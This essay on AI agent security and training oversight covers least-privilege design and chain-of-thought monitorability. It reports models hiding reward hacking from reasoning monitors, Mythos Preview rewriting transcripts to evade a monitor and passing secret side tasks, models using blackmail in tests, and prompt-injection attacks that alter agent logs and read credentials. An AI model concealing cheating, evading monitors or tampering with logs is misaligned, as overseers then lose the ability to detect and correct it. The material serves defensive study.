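A sandbox can make many approval prompts unnecessary. The engineer could copy the hour of payment logs into a sandbox that has no network access and let the agent run any analysis on the copy. The agent cannot reach the original logs or the alert rules, so nobody has to approve individual commands. If the agent damages the copy, the engineer can make another.

According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), a sandbox keeps the agent away from live systems and credentials, but it may block legitimate work that needs broader access, and it cannot prevent prompt injection on its own. A log line containing injected instructions could still lead the agent to a false diagnosis. If the cause of the failure is in the database's logs, the agent has to wait until someone copies those into the sandbox too. The engineer makes a few large decisions instead of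 many small ones, which works well only when the task needs a known set of files.

### When harmless permissions combine

These designs mostly examine one agent's permissions at a time. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that this misses what several agents can do together. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access, or write something that a more powerful agent reads and acts on.

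Suppose the diagnosing agent can read one hour of logs and write its findings in a ticket. A second agent reads tickets and approves requests for access, but cannot read any logs. Although each set of permissions looks harmless, the combination can expose data. If the findings persuade the second agent to approve access to a month of customer records, permission to write a ticket has become a way to get those records. A hostile instruction in the log could also reach the second agent through the ticket.

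Parisel's method draws a graph of the company's agents. It adds an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their combined reach is at or above a threshold. The reach depends on how far apart their resources are in the company's structure. For two resources a and b, the distance is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

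where D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If two resources have only the whole company in common, D is 0. With F at 1.75, their distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. In Parisel's invented company, finance and engineering both belong to an operations division at depth 1, so the distance between their sensitive resources is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. Two resources in the same small department, at depth 3, are only 0.014 apart. Parisel set the threshold at the distance between finance and engineering.

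An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The method reports a problem if one agent can influence another and either one approves the other's access, as in the ticket example. It also reports connected agents that can together reach areas the company wants to keep apart. Each arrow needs explicit permission, and a separate limit restricts how widely one agent's effective autonomy may spread.

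Parisel deliberately assumes the worst case, in which an agent can use every permission of any agent it can influence, so the method may produce many warnings about influence that would never occur in practice. A company using the method must also map its resources, label their sensitivity, record who can approve what, and repeat the analysis whenever permissions change. Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company, so it is not yet known how many real problems it would find.

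The formula also has a gap that affects control channels. When two agents share a file or a queue, it measures the distance between what the first can write and what the second can read, but leaves out what the second can write. Suppose the diagnosing agent can write only tickets, and another agent reads only tickets but can edit every alert rule. The distance is zero, so with any threshold above zero the graph has no arrow between them. A company could avoid this by recording the two agents as able to exchange messages, because the formula then includes all their actions.

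The general argument holds without the formula. Saltzer and Schroeder showed with their question about O'Hara that a file's access list alone cannot tell an auditor who might gain access to the file. When agents are involved, the auditor also has to ask whom each agent could persuade.

### Tasks whose needs nobody can list

Surapani and colleagues want a separate authorisation decision for each tool call instead of broad trust at the start of a task. An agent's needs often become clearer as it works, so its permissions can become narrower. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent that has to post a summary on Slack first looks up the user's Slack name. The policy then lets it send messages only to that name.

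In other tasks, an agent finds that it needs more access as it works. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it highly desirable for users to be able to give incomplete instructions and let the agent work out the rest. They describe an agent that is asked to summarise a reported software problem, discovers that the problem depends on another, and summarises both. The payment failure may similarly have begun with a change to the database the night before, and an engineer could list every log the agent would need only if they were already close to finding the cause.

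In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of agent products, eight developers limited which tools their agents could use and how, and nine added access controls on data and tools. One developer's agent had become a "predefined workflow" instead of a fully adaptable system. Permissions for such a workflow are easy to write because the steps are known, but the workflow lacks the flexibility that distinguishes an agent from ordinary automation.

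The disagreement about the diagnosing agent is mostly over what it should be allowed to read. Nobody can predict which logs it will need. Diagnosing a failure never requires changing a log or an alert rule, so a company could permanently prohibit those changes and allow broader read access. The risks of reading customers' data and hostile text are smaller if the agent can send its findings only to the engineer.

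Permissions for repairs are harder to set. An agent restarting the payment service may need to silence an alert for five minutes so that the restart does not wake the whole team. A permanent ban on changing alerts would prevent this, so the company would need to approve a change to that one alert for a fixed time, or have a person do it.

A gentler option is to influence which tools the agent chooses. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* examines whether an agent that can see how much power each tool has will choose a weaker one that would also work. Earlier access-control researchers similarly proposed charging users more for riskier access. Influencing the agent's choice could reduce unnecessary use of powerful tools without refusing anything, but the model still chooses, so this approach cannot replace a firm limit on access to control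 channels.

### Counting false denials

A defence that refuses every tool call stops every attack, so the attack success rate alone is a poor measure of whether a defence is worth using. Surapani and colleagues propose measuring false denials (refusals of legitimate actions) and the burden on users as well as the attacks blocked. Jing's system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, and few other systems have a figure for false denials.

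Small error rates add up over a long task. If a defence independently refuses each legitimate call with a probability of 1%, a diagnosis that needs 50 such calls has a 39% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The agent may still finish by a longer route or by asking the engineer for help. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would then record a success but not the lost time.

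Researchers have also begun to measure the excess access that remains after a defence is applied. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* mentions one such project, Ajar. Such a measure would distinguish a policy that lets the diagnosing agent read one hour of logs from one that lets it read a year's, even if both stopped every attack in a benchmark.

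Reporting these errors separately for reading data and for making changes would help. Wrongly refusing a log request may delay the engineer by a few minutes during an outage, but if an agent is wrongly allowed to change an alert rule, nobody may hear about the next outage until customers complain.

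## Keeping training rewards from reading monitored reasoning, 2025 to 2026

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, helps overseers monitor a model because it often states what the model is about to do. During training, software called reward code scores the model's work. A company can spoil the chain of thought as a monitoring channel by letting reward code read it. The code cannot alter the reasoning it reads, but its scores influence what the model writes next time.

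In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times. Reward code scores each attempt, called an episode, and the training software then adjusts the model so that text from high-scoring episodes becomes more likely and text from low-scoring ones less likely. The adjustment affects the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

Suppose a coding model is asked to repair a program, and in two episodes it makes the tests pass without repairing anything. In the first episode, the model admits this in its reasoning. In the second, it discusses the program without mentioning the cheating. If the reward code receives only the test results, both episodes score 1, so the reward favours neither kind of reasoning. If the reward code includes a grading model that reads the reasoning and deducts half a point for admitted cheating, the first episode scores 0.5 and the second still scores 1. Training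 then favours reasoning that omits the cheating. It also favours honest repairs, which lose no points, so the model may improve while its reasoning becomes worse evidence of whether it cheated.

Training can penalise admissions even if nobody planned it. If a grading model gives higher scores to confident text, a sentence such as "I am not sure this is allowed" may lower the score of the model being trained.

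### OpenAI's penalty on reasoning

An experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) made the concern prominent. OpenAI was training a reasoning model to make partly written programs pass their tests, and used GPT-4o to monitor it for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

The researchers then connected a monitor to the reward, so that the model lost points whenever its reasoning triggered an alert. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without this penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

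An overseer who counted alerts would have badly overestimated the improvement. In an invented example, the ordinary model cheats in 50 of 100 episodes and the monitor catches 45 of them, while the penalised model cheats in 30 of 100 and the monitor catches one. Alerts fall by 98%, but cheating falls by only 40%. OpenAI's result follows the same pattern.

In this part of the experiment, the monitor read only the reasoning, because OpenAI wanted to isolate the effect of the penalty. A monitor that also examined the model's changes to the program might have caught some of the hidden cheating. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the reasoning stopped being useful to the monitor, but much weaker evidence that the cheating was undetectable. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on reasoning, and to be extremely cautious even with light pressure, because it is hard to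 measure when a model begins to hide its intent.

### Pressure that does not need read access

In July 2025, 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be informative. On hard tasks, the model may need to write down intermediate steps to complete the task. On easier tasks, it may tend to write them down even when it doesn't need to. Training can weaken this tendency more easily than it can weaken the need, so written reasoning is less reliable evidence about misbehaviour that requires little reasoning.

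Reward code that reads the reasoning puts direct pressure on it, but Korbak and colleagues also describe several indirect kinds:

- The same parts of the model produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give pleasing answers may change its reasoning too.
- People who rate answers may see the reasoning and let it affect their ratings. If developers use those ratings to build a grading model, the preference carries over even though the grading model never reads any reasoning.
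- Developers may use a monitor to find faults in training tasks and repair them. Over several training runs, the faults that survive will tend to be those the monitor misses.

Small experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* support the first of these. Penalising a model's answers for mentioning a certain form of cheating also removed the mentions from its reasoning, even when they were relevant to completing the task. These were early results from toy tasks, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a large model. But they suggest that preventing the reward code from reading the reasoning removes only part of the pressure on it.

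### The error in training Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed the risks of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's stated practice was not to train against monitoring of a model's reasoning or internal activity, but it reported two exceptions. First, it had applied a filter with access to reasoning to some of the transcripts from earlier models that it used as training examples. Second, a technical error gave reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes.

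The error affected three groups of environments, which are training tasks together with their tools and reward code. The groups covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM tasks. In some of the environments, the reward code included a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would probably like them. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

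Anthropic had a rule against this access, but evidently the software that passed records to the reward code did not enforce it everywhere. A language-model agent has the same weakness when its only protection is a system prompt that forbids dangerous actions.

Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considered it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to think about something without writing it down and to keep a secret while working. SHADE-Arena, a test of how often a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, showed a success rate of about 3.8% for Mythos Preview in runs with long reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. On a second test of the same kind, Mythos Preview performed about as well as its predecessor. Because Mythos Preview was also much more capable overall,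 these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the error. Anthropic would have to train a similar model without the error to do that, which would be expensive.

More reassuringly, the model did no worse on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was probably not using the exact wording as a private code. But a paraphrase cannot restore what the reasoning omitted, and omission was the main problem in OpenAI's experiment.

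### Monitors held out of training

Hiding the reasoning from reward code does little good if a monitor reads the reasoning and sends its verdict to the reward code. OpenAI deliberately set up its experiment this way. The verdicts need the same protection as the reasoning. Anthropic says it does not directly train against its alignment audits or the monitors it uses during training or after deployment. A monitor kept apart in this way is called a held-out monitor.

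Anthropic compares the arrangement to the standard practice of training a model on one dataset, tuning it on a second and testing it on a third. If a held-out monitor finds a problem, engineers build a small, fixed test that recreates it. They try remedies on that test and draw the training data from a different source. The monitor can then provide independent evidence of whether the remedy worked.

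This separation takes time. Anthropic needed several months to develop remedies for models that used blackmail in test scenarios, partly because it wanted training data very unlike the test scenarios. Training directly on those scenarios would probably have been quicker, but a good result might then have meant only that the model had learned them.

Anthropic also tested what happens when a monitor's reasoning becomes available to the model it monitors. It took transcripts of cheating that one key component of its monitoring reliably detected, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make them harder to detect. With one attempt and no feedback, the model never reduced detection below the level that Anthropic treats as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded for about 40% of the tested kinds of cheating.

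Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor. That is reasonable, but confidence in the monitor then depends on it really being separate from training. If an error sent the monitor's verdicts to reward code, the harder test would become much more relevant. The separation is also incomplete by design, since Anthropic changes its training in response to what the monitors find, which is the third kind of indirect pressure listed by Korbak and colleagues.

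### Redwood Research's criticism and the August report

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected mainly that such errors had recurred. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it pointed out that an earlier, separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to training rewards in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after that error. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

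Redwood suspected that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all, though it called this wild speculation. It estimated that someone could have noticed the fault in the earlier models within a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on new environments would have taken about two person-weeks to set up.

An engineer can correct the reward code in an afternoon, but that does not undo what the model has already learned from the scores. The damage may also outlast the model, because Anthropic starts training a new model partly on transcripts from older ones. A later model could then learn to omit the same things even if its own reward code never reads any reasoning.

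Redwood Research's criticism is mostly about later models, whose developers may have to rely on such measurements when deciding whether to continue. The group did not present the error as an immediate danger, noting that Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on readable reasoning and that the company probably took more care with the parts it did rely on. It also praised Anthropic for disclosing the error.

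Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supported this criticism. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its estimates of exposure for six models, from 0.2% of trained episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. The latter is lower than April's 8%, possibly because the two estimates count different things. Two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had a rate of 2.7%. The company admitted that it had believed almost all the sources of exposure were gone and then found more.

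According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes that the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to a monitor, which would be a clear change from the uncertainty it expressed in April. A news summary on Webull, an investment site, reports that the 2.7% figure is a lower bound and that new controls are meant to reduce exposure to below 0.1%.

Outsiders have had little chance to check these numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working this way can test the company's argument but cannot count the exposed episodes.

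### How many episodes an audit must check

Redwood Research suggested that someone could have found the 8% fault by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If a share *p* of episodes is faulty, a random sample of *n* episodes misses the fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the April fault, this is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002, so the audit would almost certainly have succeeded. It works much less well for rarer faults:

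| Share of episodes exposed | Source of the figure | Chance that 100 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 0.02% | 36 |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August estimate | 0.5% | 58 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 6.5% | 110 |
| 1.4% | Opus 4.7 | 24% | 213 |
| 0.27% | Opus 4.8 | 76% | about 1,100 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6 | 82% | about 1,500 |
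| 0.1% | Anthropic's target | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error | 99% | about 30,000 |

To confirm that Anthropic has met its target, an auditor needs about 3,000 records with no exposures. Finding the rarest fault this way would require software, because nobody will carefully read 30,000 long records.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every exposure. An auditor who overlooks half of them would miss the 8% fault with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. An auditor who does not know that reward code should never receive reasoning might miss the fault every time, because the record would look normal. Redwood also raised this problem and suggested that poor communication may have contributed to the error.

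### Sampling by environment

Checking random episodes is inefficient because the fault is in an environment's code. If that code passes reasoning to the reward calculation, it probably does so in every episode from that environment, or at least in every episode that follows the same code path. The auditor therefore needs to check every environment, including those that training rarely uses.

Suppose one of a company's 2,000 environments is faulty and supplies 0.01% of the episodes. Random sampling needs about 30,000 records for a 95% chance of including one from that environment. Taking one record from each environment needs only 2,000 and is certain to find the fault, provided that the fault appears in every episode from that environment.

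Some faults appear only occasionally. For example, an environment might call a grading model only when its ordinary tests give no clear result, say in one episode out of five. An auditor who checked one record at random would miss the fault 80% of the time, and checking 14 would reduce that to about 4%. The auditor can check fewer records by reading the code and choosing records that cover each path through it.

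A company can also sample by environment before training starts, by running each new environment a few times as soon as a team submits it, whereas it has no representative sample of episodes until it has trained a model. It has to repeat the check whenever someone changes the environment or the software that environments share. Redwood also suggested auditing the most influential parts of training more closely, such as the end, where the earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated.

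### Altering only the reasoning

Software can test for exposure without a person reading any records. Redwood Research proposed taking a finished episode, changing only its reasoning, and running the reward code again. Because the answer and actions are identical, any change in the reward must come from the reasoning.

Grading models may give the same record slightly different scores each time, so the tester first has to measure that variation. Suppose scores out of 10 vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the tester scores the original and the altered record 25 times each. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/25), or about 0.14. The tester could reliably detect a shift of half a point, but not one of a tenth of a point.

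A tester should alter the reasoning in several ways, such as deleting it, lengthening it and adding an admission of cheating, because a single alteration can miss an effect on the reward. For example, if the reward code penalises only long reasoning, replacing one paragraph with another of equal length does not change the reward. Even several alterations may miss reward code that receives the reasoning but does not use it in the tested episodes. To catch this, the tester can put a random string in the reasoning and search for it in the reward code's input.

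Neither test detects indirect pressure. Even if training on answers has changed how the model reasons, the reward will stay the same when the tester alters the reasoning, because the reward code doesn't read the reasoning.

### Removing the reasoning before scoring

Tests find faults in environments that already exist. A more reliable arrangement is to remove the reasoning from every record before any reward code receives it, so that a team building a new environment cannot expose it by accident. This applies least privilege to the training system:

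| Component | Reasoning | Answer and actions | Monitor's verdicts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | none | read | none | write |
| Monitor | read | read | write | none |
| Training software | read | read | none | read |

The training software needs access to the reasoning because it trains the model on everything the model wrote. It should therefore run separately from the reward code, which could otherwise fetch the full record from shared memory or storage.

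The shared software should copy only the fields on a permitted list into a new record, instead of deleting the field called "reasoning". A rule that deletes one field will miss reasoning that a team stores under another name or inside a transcript of the whole conversation. Copying only permitted fields leaves that reasoning out, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

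Field names do not protect reasoning that a model writes in its answer, because reward code has to read the answer. Redwood's post suggests that this may matter more than the accidents, because Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between the reasoning field and the answer, and sometimes reason in their answers. Rewards then put pressure on that reasoning, and habits a model learns in either place may carry over to the other.

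### What the restriction costs developers

The first drawback is inconvenience for teams that build environments. They need to rewrite reward code that takes a full transcript as input, and an engineer investigating an episode's strange score can no longer see the full record in that input. The company can give engineers a separate tool for reading complete records. Using the tool does not change the reward calculation, but the fixes engineers make afterward still put some indirect pressure on reasoning.

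Checking old environments can take a lot of work. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese account of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026 to review them. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. The review looked for broken tasks, wrong settings and tasks that rewarded cheating, so its length is consistent with Redwood's estimate of two person-weeks for a narrower check. A company that already has to inspect every environment could also look for reasoning exposed to training rewards with little extra work.

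The restriction causes more difficulty for developers who want to correct reasoning directly. They may want it to be shorter, to use only valid steps or to avoid offensive language, and the obvious method is to reward reasoning that does so. If the aim is only to show users acceptable text, OpenAI recommends having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning. The monitor can then still read the original, and developers don't have to train the reasoning model to write differently.

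A summary does not help if the reasoning itself is bad. A model that reaches correct answers through invalid steps may fail on the next problem, and rewarding only the answer may not correct this. Korbak and colleagues consider it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could make models substantially safer. They would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in a model's behaviour. They also suggest returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training.

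A company could allow such supervision as an explicit exception, limited to named environments, and measure how much misbehaviour a held-out monitor catches before and after training. The measurement needs test cases in which the company knows the model misbehaved. Otherwise, a fall in alerts could mean either that the model behaves better or that it has stopped mentioning the misbehaviour in its reasoning.

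## Logs, policies and stop controls in agent systems, 2025 to 2026

A company that keeps its reward code away from a model's reasoning still has to protect the log, the permission policy and the stop control when the model goes to work as an agent. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues examined how well agent runtimes do this by comparing them with operating systems, which have had to restrain untrusted users for decades. Each part of an agent system has a counterpart:

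| Agent system | Operating system | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Untrusted source of requests |
| Agent runtime | Kernel | Carries out or refuses requests |
| Tools | System calls | Define which requests are possible |
| Skills (written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with their own programs) | Programs | Combine requests into larger jobs |
| Text in the model's context | Memory | Temporary storage |
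| Files | Disk | Permanent storage |
| Gateway for messages | Network | Communication with outsiders |
| Timers | Scheduler | Start work at set times |

Pirch and colleagues assume that an attacker can get the model to write anything, so they do not rely on its judgement for security. Operating systems treat users the same way, because they have to stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email.

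Agent systems differ from operating systems in two ways. An operating system's kernel runs beneath users' programs, and the hardware stops those programs from changing it. Many current agents lack this separation, but a developer can add it with existing techniques. A processor can also block the execution of anything in memory marked as data, but nobody has an equally reliable way to mark text so that a model will not follow instructions in it.

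### Four runtimes under test

The team tested four open-source runtimes, each the most popular of its type on GitHub. OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's machine and works with files, email, calendars and messaging accounts. IronClaw reimplements the same idea with security as the top priority. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code so that people can check it. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra controls.

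Each runtime had its own virtual machine, which the team restored to the same state before every test. Small tracing programs in the Linux kernel observed what happened, so the results did not depend on the agent's own log. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in any of three attempts. The table gives the results that concern logs, isolation and privileges, then the total for all 16 attacks:

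| Attacker's goal | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the agent's log | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Evade the security audit | Succeeded | Not applicable | Not applicable | Succeeded |
| Read another user's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Change another user's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Change the agent's configuration | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
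| Overwrite the agent's code | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Read stored credentials | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Successes among applicable attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw failed every test. NemoClaw's container kept the agent from changing its own code and configuration, but the log was evidently still within the agent's reach. Nanobot was the only runtime whose log survived, although Pirch and colleagues found that it had no log protection of its own. The log was probably protected by Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default and which the team switched on.

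Pirch and colleagues also reviewed the four designs and found that none kept the text from one tool call separate from the text of the next. Privilege management was limited at best. IronClaw, for example, had only four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools.

Using a different model did not reliably prevent the attacks. The team repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models, including GPT-5.5. Altering the log still worked with all three on IronClaw and with two on OpenClaw. GPT-5.5 resisted some other attacks, and in one test it returned another user's secret only in redacted form.

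The study is good evidence that these attacks are possible, but it gives little information about how often they would work, because the team counted an attack that succeeded once in three attempts the same as one that succeeded all three times. The team mostly used default settings, so a skilled administrator could make the systems more secure. But most users are not skilled administrators, and Pirch and colleagues reasonably argue that security should not depend on users' expertise.

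### Moving the log out of the tools' reach

Most of these runtimes keep a plain log file that their own tools can overwrite. Pirch and colleagues therefore propose giving only the runtime write access and making the file append-only or tamper-evident. They would also leave unneeded private data out of the log.

The write restriction works only if the runtime and its tools run under different accounts, so the developer has to separate them before protecting the file.

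The developer also has to decide what to record. Besides tool calls, Pirch and colleagues list permission checks, refused messages, newly installed skills, uses of credentials and changes to the agent's memory. Memory changes are easy to overlook. If an agent saves a false note on Monday and acts on it on Friday, a log of Friday's tool calls will show a strange action with no apparent cause.

### A separated design for the coding agent

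The coding agent from the first section needs five protections, and recent systems supply most of them.

Each agent needs its own identity. If 40 agents shared one account, a log entry could show that the account had changed a file, but not which agent had changed it. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that issues a digital certificate to each agent when it starts and deletes the agent's network identity when it stops. Every service the agent contacts can then identify it. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends recording the responsible person, the agent and the task separately.

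Credentials should stay outside the model's process. Agyn gives each password or key only to the container that needs it, usually the tool server's, and never to the agent's container. Hostile text then cannot make the model reveal a password, because the model's process does not have one. The text may still make the model send the tool server a request that uses the password, which makes the server a confused deputy. OpenAI's guide therefore recommends short-lived credentials, each limited to one task and one resource, with a separate check at the resource.

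The agent should not write its own log. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, presents a system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), in which the agent runs in a sandbox and can reach files, programs and the network only through a separate program called a broker. The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. It checks the agent's signature on the request.
2. It works out which file, program or network address the request will really affect.
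3. It applies the policy to that file, program or address.
4. It waits for a person's approval if the policy requires one.
5. It carries out the request.
6. It records the outcome.

The broker also writes a signed record of its decision before the request has any effect, so an action that crashes the system still leaves a trace. The records form a hash chain.

The second stage protects against mismatches between a name and the thing it refers to. For example, if a policy forbids the agent to read a certain file but the file has another name, a check on names alone will miss it. The agent could then read the file even though the policy was intact and the log accurate.

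ZTAC's broker comes close to Anderson's reference monitor. Every request has to pass through it, and its trusted code is short enough for one person to read, at 3,164 lines. That figure excludes outside libraries, and the broker still depends on the operating system's kernel.

A broker's log gives only part of the explanation, so OpenAI's guide recommends combining records from three sources. The access gateway records the attempted action and the authority behind it, the machine's records show the state of the system at the time, and the agent's runtime can help explain the action's purpose. Comparing the runtime's record of an action with the machine's can also reveal discrepancies that neither would show alone.

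The agent should not be able to write its own policy. On Agyn, the agent's instructions, tools, secrets and resource limits are in files that a team can review and version like code. An agent could draft a change to those files, but a person would have to approve it. ZTAC applies a single policy both at the broker and in the sandbox around each program the broker starts, so that the agent can't use a permitted program to do something the broker would have refused.

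### A stop that stays stopped

A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. An engineer who types "stop" into the conversation depends on the runtime to deliver the message and the model to obey it, so the engineer also needs a way to end the process through an account and a connection that the agent cannot access.

Ending the agent's process may not stop all the work it has started. OpenAI's guide points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Suppose the coding agent has asked another service to install a new version of the company's software, which takes 20 minutes. If the engineer ends the agent's process after five minutes, the installation continues, and the service may still hold a valid token. If the engineer revokes only the token, the agent keeps working on anything that doesn't need it. The engineer has to do both and then check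 whether the installation has stopped.

An agent may also start again by itself. OpenClaw and similar runtimes wake at set times or when a message arrives. Agyn shuts down idle agents after five minutes by default, and the next message starts a new one with the same saved files. This saves money, but ending one process only pauses the agent. A real stop also has to disable whatever starts the agent and, like an industrial shutdown, last until somebody deliberately reverses it.

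OpenAI's guide recommends that companies practise responding to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data before they give agents broad autonomy.

### Milliseconds and unfinished work

Commey tested ZTAC against 74 attacks and used files, service logs and other evidence, rather than the broker's reply, to check whether each attack reached its goal.

| Protection | Successful attacks out of 74 |
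|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| List of permitted tools and a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| ZTAC | 2, with 14 more held for a person's decision |

Two attacks succeeded by hiding a secret in messages to a permitted address, which the design does not try to prevent. A careless reviewer who approved all 14 held requests could raise the number of successful attacks to 16.

The broker added little delay. A request that did nothing took a median of 4.0 milliseconds to pass through it, and programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer to run. A task with 300 requests, 50 of which also start programs, would take about two seconds longer, which is negligible in an hour-long job.

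Unfinished work is a bigger problem than the delay. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven full workflows. This gap would be expected, since a workflow needs many operations and a single refusal can end it. Seven workflows are too few to estimate a failure rate, but even a rate much lower than three in seven would annoy a programmer more than the delay.

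ZTAC is a prototype for Macs, and Commey designed both it and the attacks used to test it. During development, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of which involved the problem it was meant to prevent, a mismatch between a name and the thing it refers to. Disclosing the flaws makes the other results easier to believe, but the flaws suggest that even a careful developer will miss some cases. Benkovich and Valkov, whose company makes Agyn, report no measurements of delay or of attacks stopped.

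### Hostile text in a protected log

As the payment failure example showed, a log can carry hostile instructions from outside the company to any agent that reads it. These instructions can arrive in error messages, web addresses and file names as well as in text that customers type.

Protecting a log against changes does not protect the agents that read it from hostile instructions. A tamper-evident log shows that nobody has altered an entry since the system wrote it, but a hostile instruction may have been in the entry from the start. An append-only log makes the problem slightly worse, because an administrator who finds the instruction cannot delete it, and a later reader may be an agent with far more rights than the one that first recorded it.

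When a runtime condenses an agent's context, it may save the result to memory. Pirch and colleagues warn that this can preserve malicious instructions from a log and influence later tasks.

Monitors are often language models that read logs, so forbidding language models to read logs, though the simplest rule, would deprive companies of these monitors as well as help with debugging. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time reviewers, so most transcripts would go unread without a model to read them.

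A better approach is to limit what the monitor can see and do. The runtime can fill in much of a log entry, including the time, the tool's name and a result code. A monitor can check these fields for many problems without seeing any outside text. When it needs the full text, it should work like Willison's quarantined model, with no tools except one for recording a verdict.

Some companies will want agents to respond to incidents as well as report them. OpenAI's guide would limit automatic responses to containment measures that someone has approved in advance. A misled agent then could not restore access to a dangerous service, though it might cut off a healthy one, which would be inconvenient but reversible.

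### Agents that extend themselves

All these protections depend on somebody knowing which tools the agent has. OpenClaw and similar agents can install new skills from online marketplaces or change their own code. According to Pirch and colleagues, those marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

A fixed policy is hard to combine with an agent that can add its own tools. If the policy blocks every unlisted tool, the agent can install new tools but not use them. If the policy automatically allows whatever the agent installs, the agent is effectively writing its own policy. Asking the user about each new tool brings back the approval fatigue described earlier.

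Skills make this harder because a skill mostly describes how to reach a goal, and the model selects which tools to call as it follows the description. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions on different runs, so a reviewer who approves the text can't know exactly which operations it will lead to.

Tools, like agents' permissions, can be harmful in combination. OpenAI's guide gives the example of one tool that reads sensitive data and another that sends messages to outsiders. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and each further tool adds at least 20 more, so testing every pair by hand after each installation is impractical.

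NemoClaw prevents the agent from changing its configuration, but the agent can still register new tools and redirect trusted ones. Pirch and colleagues recommend a list of tools that the agent cannot change. This is safer, but it removes the feature that made OpenClaw popular.

A company can keep some of the flexibility by separating temporary tools from permanent ones. The coding agent could write any program inside a sandbox and use it for the current task, with no more rights than the task already has. A person would have to review the program before it became a permanent tool or gained access to anything new. OpenAI's guide recommends a similar pause when an update gives an existing tool a new ability, for example when a connection that could only read records becomes able to change them.

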